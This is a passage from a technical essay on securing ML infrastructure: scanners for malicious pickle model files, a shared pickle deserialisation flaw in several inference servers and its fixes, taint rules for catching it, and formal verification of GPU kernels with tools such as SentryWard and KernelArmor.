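Qin and colleagues object that both kinds of list classify functions by name. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attacks can use it, but YOLO model files use it only to find the part of the network that processes an image. All three scanners that the researchers tested still flagged these models as unsafe.

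They also ran one of the 84 "malicious" models from PickleBall's test data in isolation and concluded that it was harmless. If they are right, PickleBall stopped 83 attacks and loaded 201 of 253 harmless models (79.4%), which hardly changes the result.

Their scanner, DITTO, works through a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records what each would do. It then discards the routine steps, which on average cuts the record from 2,995 entries to 404. A language model reads the rest and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. The researchers tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates in this table cover only the files that each scanner managed to process:

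| Scanner | Files processed (of 1,051) | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |
| DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano | 1,051 | 26.1% | 0.3% |
| DITTO with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,051 | 0% | 0% |

With its default model, DITTO is far more accurate than the older scanners and takes about four seconds per file. But its results depend on the model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small, old model, it missed 24 attacks. Qin and colleagues explain that these were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message, and the model apparently passed them because they did no damage. With the default model, DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the model's reasoning described the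 file as harmless but its verdict was still "likely malicious".

DITTO's perfect detection rate is therefore a measured result, without a guarantee like the one for PickleBall's loader. Anyone can audit DITTO's record of a file's instructions by regenerating it and seeing which function the file would call with which arguments. A company could usefully combine the two tools by loading models through PickleBall by default and having somebody read DITTO's record for the harmless models that PickleBall refuses, about a fifth of them.

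### One mistake in many inference servers

An inference server is a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests to it. Large models run on several machines, which have to send each other data. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described how several inference servers came to read network messages with pickle, which let anyone who could send a message run code on the server.

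Oligo's researchers first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The code used `recv_pyobj`, a convenient function from the Python version of ZeroMQ, a messaging library. In simplified form, the function does this:

```python
def recv_pyobj(socket):
    message = socket.recv()
    return socket.decode(message, pickle.loads)
```

A programmer who calls `recv_pyobj` may not realize that it uses pickle. Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

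Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data. NVIDIA kept pickle but added a check that each message carries a code computed with a secret key. Oligo lists vLLM as fixed because a new engine without the flaw became the default. According to *CVE-2025-30165* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old engine and advised anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network.

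In March 2026, CERT/CC reported two more cases of the same mistake in SGLang, as well as an SGLang script for replaying crash reports that opened pickle files without any checks. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. NVD entries describe the same flaw in LightLLM, another inference server (*CVE-2026-26220*), and in LeRobot, a robotics library (*CVE-2026-25874*, 2026).

### Writing the mistake down as a rule

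These projects needed a rule that no bytes received from the network may reach pickle. It is a taint rule, with network functions as sources and pickle's loading functions as sinks, and how much it catches depends on how its author words it. The table applies four versions to the published flaws, assuming that the analyser follows every flow of data correctly:

| Rule: warn if... | Llama Stack (ZeroMQ) | SGLang 2026 (ZeroMQ) | LightLLM (WebSocket) | LeRobot (gRPC) | SGLang replay script (file) |
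|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the project calls `recv_pyobj` | yes | no | no | no | no |
| the project calls pickle's loading functions directly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ZeroMQ data reaches pickle | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| any network data reaches pickle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

A model that wrote a checker from Meta's patch might well produce the first version, which would have missed SGLang's 2026 flaws because that code received the bytes and called pickle in two separate steps. The third version fails when a project sends messages in a different way. The fourth catches all the network flaws and misses the replay script only because the script reads from a file.

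The second version needs no data-flow analysis, but it warns about every direct use of pickle. Orca Security, whose researcher found SGLang's two network flaws, counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads` in that project, some of which may handle only trusted data.

A flow rule is also a good way to test a repair. One proposed patch for SGLang had two parts. The first made the server read messages in a safer format but fall back to pickle if that failed. Network data could still reach pickle, so the fourth rule would rightly keep warning. The second part made the server accept connections only from its own machine. This removes the remote attack, but the rule would still warn because it doesn't check who can connect.

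If the rule's author lists the check of NVIDIA's secret key as a sanitiser, the warning disappears, and the guarantee then depends on the key staying secret. The check might not be enough in vLLM's old engine, where an attacker who takes over the main machine could use it to attack the others. The main machine would need the key for its normal work, so the attacker would presumably have it too.

### Soundness in Python

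Even with the right rule, a clean result for a Python program is weaker than one for C. This code chooses its message format from a settings file:

```python
codec = importlib.import_module(settings["codec"])
return codec.loads(message)
```

Both `json`, which is safe, and `pickle` have a function named `loads`, so the setting could be either module. The source code doesn't determine which one runs. A sound analyser has to warn unless it can rule out `pickle`, and would have to do the same for every call whose target it can't identify. Python programs can also replace functions or add attributes to objects while running. Even `recv_pyobj` is awkward to analyse, because it passes `pickle.loads` as a value to another method, and the analyser must work out that this method calls it.

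Native extensions cause a different problem, because an analyser that reads only Python can't tell what a compiled function does. Much of PyTorch is compiled C++ code, as is ZeroMQ's core. The analyser has to rely on somebody's description of each compiled function or assume the worst, as CodeQL does with library code. The best available claim is then something like "no network data reaches pickle, provided that these descriptions are correct and the program doesn't use these features". Like "sound modulo `eval`" for JavaScript, this guarantees little for a large inference server, which probably uses some of those features.

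PickleBall's analysis has the same limits. Kellas and colleagues state that it is neither sound nor precise, and for PyTorch's own classes they supplemented it with the list from PyTorch's restricted loader. The analysis can still support a guarantee because the loader enforces the resulting policy at run time. Inference servers could use the same approach. If a server can load pickle data only through a restricted loader, nobody has to prove where each message goes. Compiled code with its own pickle reader would bypass the restriction, so someone would still have to check for such code.

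### Proofs about GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at once. It is unrelated to the Linux kernel or the kernel of a proof assistant. Kernels do nearly all the arithmetic in a large model, and language models now write many of them. They are much better candidates for proof than the Python code around them, because they are short and many follow a fixed sequence of steps.

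Tools for checking GPU kernels existed before language models could help. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recounts work on GPUVerify, which aimed to prove automatically that a kernel has no data races. Donaldson's team chose this narrow property so that the tool could work without hand-written proofs, but the solvers it relied on remained fragile and hard to scale.

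Recent hardware has made the problem harder. On current NVIDIA chips, separate units copy data and multiply matrices while the threads carry on with other work. A barrier makes the multiplication wait for its data. It counts the arrivals it still expects and the bytes still on their way, and it opens when both counts are zero. Suppose that a kernel copies two blocks of $a$ and $b$ bytes and announces each copy separately. What happens depends on timing:

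| Step | Second copy announced early | First copy finishes early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start: $(1, 0)$ | start: $(1, 0)$ |
| 2 | announce first copy: $(0, a)$ | announce first copy: $(0, a)$ |
| 3 | announce second copy: $(0, a+b)$ | first copy finishes: $(0, 0)$, barrier opens |
| 4 | first copy finishes: $(0, b)$ | multiplication may read the second block before it arrives |
| 5 | second copy finishes: $(0, 0)$, barrier opens | |

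A test passes whenever the timing is favourable, which may be nearly always. Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026), in *SentryWard*, check all possible timings without running through them one by one. Let $C$ be the set of updates that should happen before the barrier opens, and let $I$ be any part of $C$ that could happen before the rest. If the barrier starts by expecting $n$ arrivals, then for every $I$ smaller than $C$, the check requires among other things that

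$$(n,0)+\sum_{e\in I}(\Delta_{\text{arrivals}}(e),\ \Delta_{\text{bytes}}(e))\ \neq\ (0,0)$$

In the faulty example, announcing and finishing the first copy gives $(1,0)+(-1,a)+(0,-a)=(0,0)$, so the kernel fails the check. If a kernel passes this check and three related ones, its barriers impose the same order on every run. SentryWard then looks for data races and for memory that the kernel releases too early. Finally, it works out a formula for each output and tries to prove that it equals the reference program's formula.

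SentryWard verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, typically in about 15 seconds each. It flagged possible errors in 64 and could not settle the other 20, mostly because their control flow depended on the data. One flagged kernel, from the FlashMLA library, had passed all 1,534 tests. When the researchers added a short delay at the suspicious point, the kernel gave wrong answers in 637 of them. Developers have since fixed errors in FlashMLA, vLLM and other projects. Not every flagged error affects users today. In one kernel from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, the compiler already inserts the missing wait, so the repair leaves the compiled code unchanged.

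The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. Each proof covers one configuration, with fixed sizes for all the data. It assumes that every write is immediately visible to all threads, which real GPUs don't always ensure. It also assumes exact arithmetic, in which $(10^8+1)-10^8$ and $(10^8-10^8)+1$ both equal 1. In 32-bit floating point, the first gives 0 because the format can store only multiples of 8 near $10^8$. A kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the reference can therefore pass the check and still give noticeably different results.

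### Kernels that must work at every size

*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) proves less about each kernel, but its proofs cover a wider range of inputs. In this system, developed mainly at NVIDIA, GPT-6 Astra writes annotations that state what each function requires, what stays true in each loop and which thread may use which memory. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, then checks that the kernel is free of memory errors and data races. Another program confirms that the model added annotations without changing the code.

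Of 740 implementations, KernelArmor proved 84 safe (11.4%), reported possible bugs in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. More than half of the reported bugs are integer overflows, such as the one in this line, shortened from a generated kernel:

```c
const float* xc = x + ((int64_t)(b * C + c)) * H * W;
```

The code, written by a language model, computes `b * C + c` in 32 bits and only then converts the position to 64 bits to leave room for large values. If `b` is 65,536, `C` is 32,768 and `c` is 0, the product is $2^{31}$, one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer.

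SentryWard would not find this overflow at ordinary sizes, because it checks one size at a time. That probably explains much of the difference between the two systems' results. It also means many of KernelArmor's 582 reports concern inputs far larger than most users have. KernelArmor, however, doesn't check whether a kernel computes the right answer.

KernelArmor's proofs also depend on the conditions the model writes for each function. If the model writes a condition that `b * C` is always below $2^{31}$, VerCors will accept the line above, but the proof doesn't apply to calls with larger values. A harness that restricts a driver's inputs creates the same problem. When the code that calls the kernel is available, KernelArmor gives it to the model to help it write realistic conditions, but a reviewer still has to read them. The proofs also assume that external libraries are correct, including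 cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic.

Kernels can be made provably safe with little loss of speed. Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 optimise kernels for 11 tasks, seven times each. Without verification, 12 of the 77 final kernels were provably safe. When the agent could keep only kernels that KernelArmor had verified, all 77 were safe, and on average they ran at 99% of the speed of the unverified ones. The agent used the reported errors to repair its code, for example by doing a calculation in 64 bits. The median verification took 12 minutes.

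### Machine-learning compilers

Many developers use compilers such as Triton and TileLang to generate GPU kernels from shorter programs. I know of no soundness proof for a whole production compiler of this kind as of late 2026. Researchers instead check individual kernels after they are generated. SentryWard verified 11 of 13 kernels from Triton and five of seven from TileLang, and flagged the other four. Developers confirmed an error in each compiler's output. Verifying a kernel shows only that the compiler worked correctly for that kernel, so each new one needs its own check.

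Other tools have similar restrictions. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents Volta, which proves that two kernels compute the same results. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) notes that Volta works only if the control flow and the pattern of memory accesses are fixed in advance. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a personal project, proves that the formulas for training several kinds of network are correct. It can't prove that IREE, the compiler that turns these formulas into machine code, is correct, so it compares the compiled code's results with those of three independent methods.

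Keystone, a project that Donaldson recently started with colleagues in London and Lausanne, aims to build verified software for serving language models. If it succeeds, it could replace some of the Python code that is hard to analyse.

None of these checks shows anything about how a trained model behaves. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude tampering with the weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop, and SafeTensors can store any weights. SentryWard's proofs hold for every value of a kernel's inputs, which include the weights, so the same proof applies even if someone has trained the model to give bad advice.
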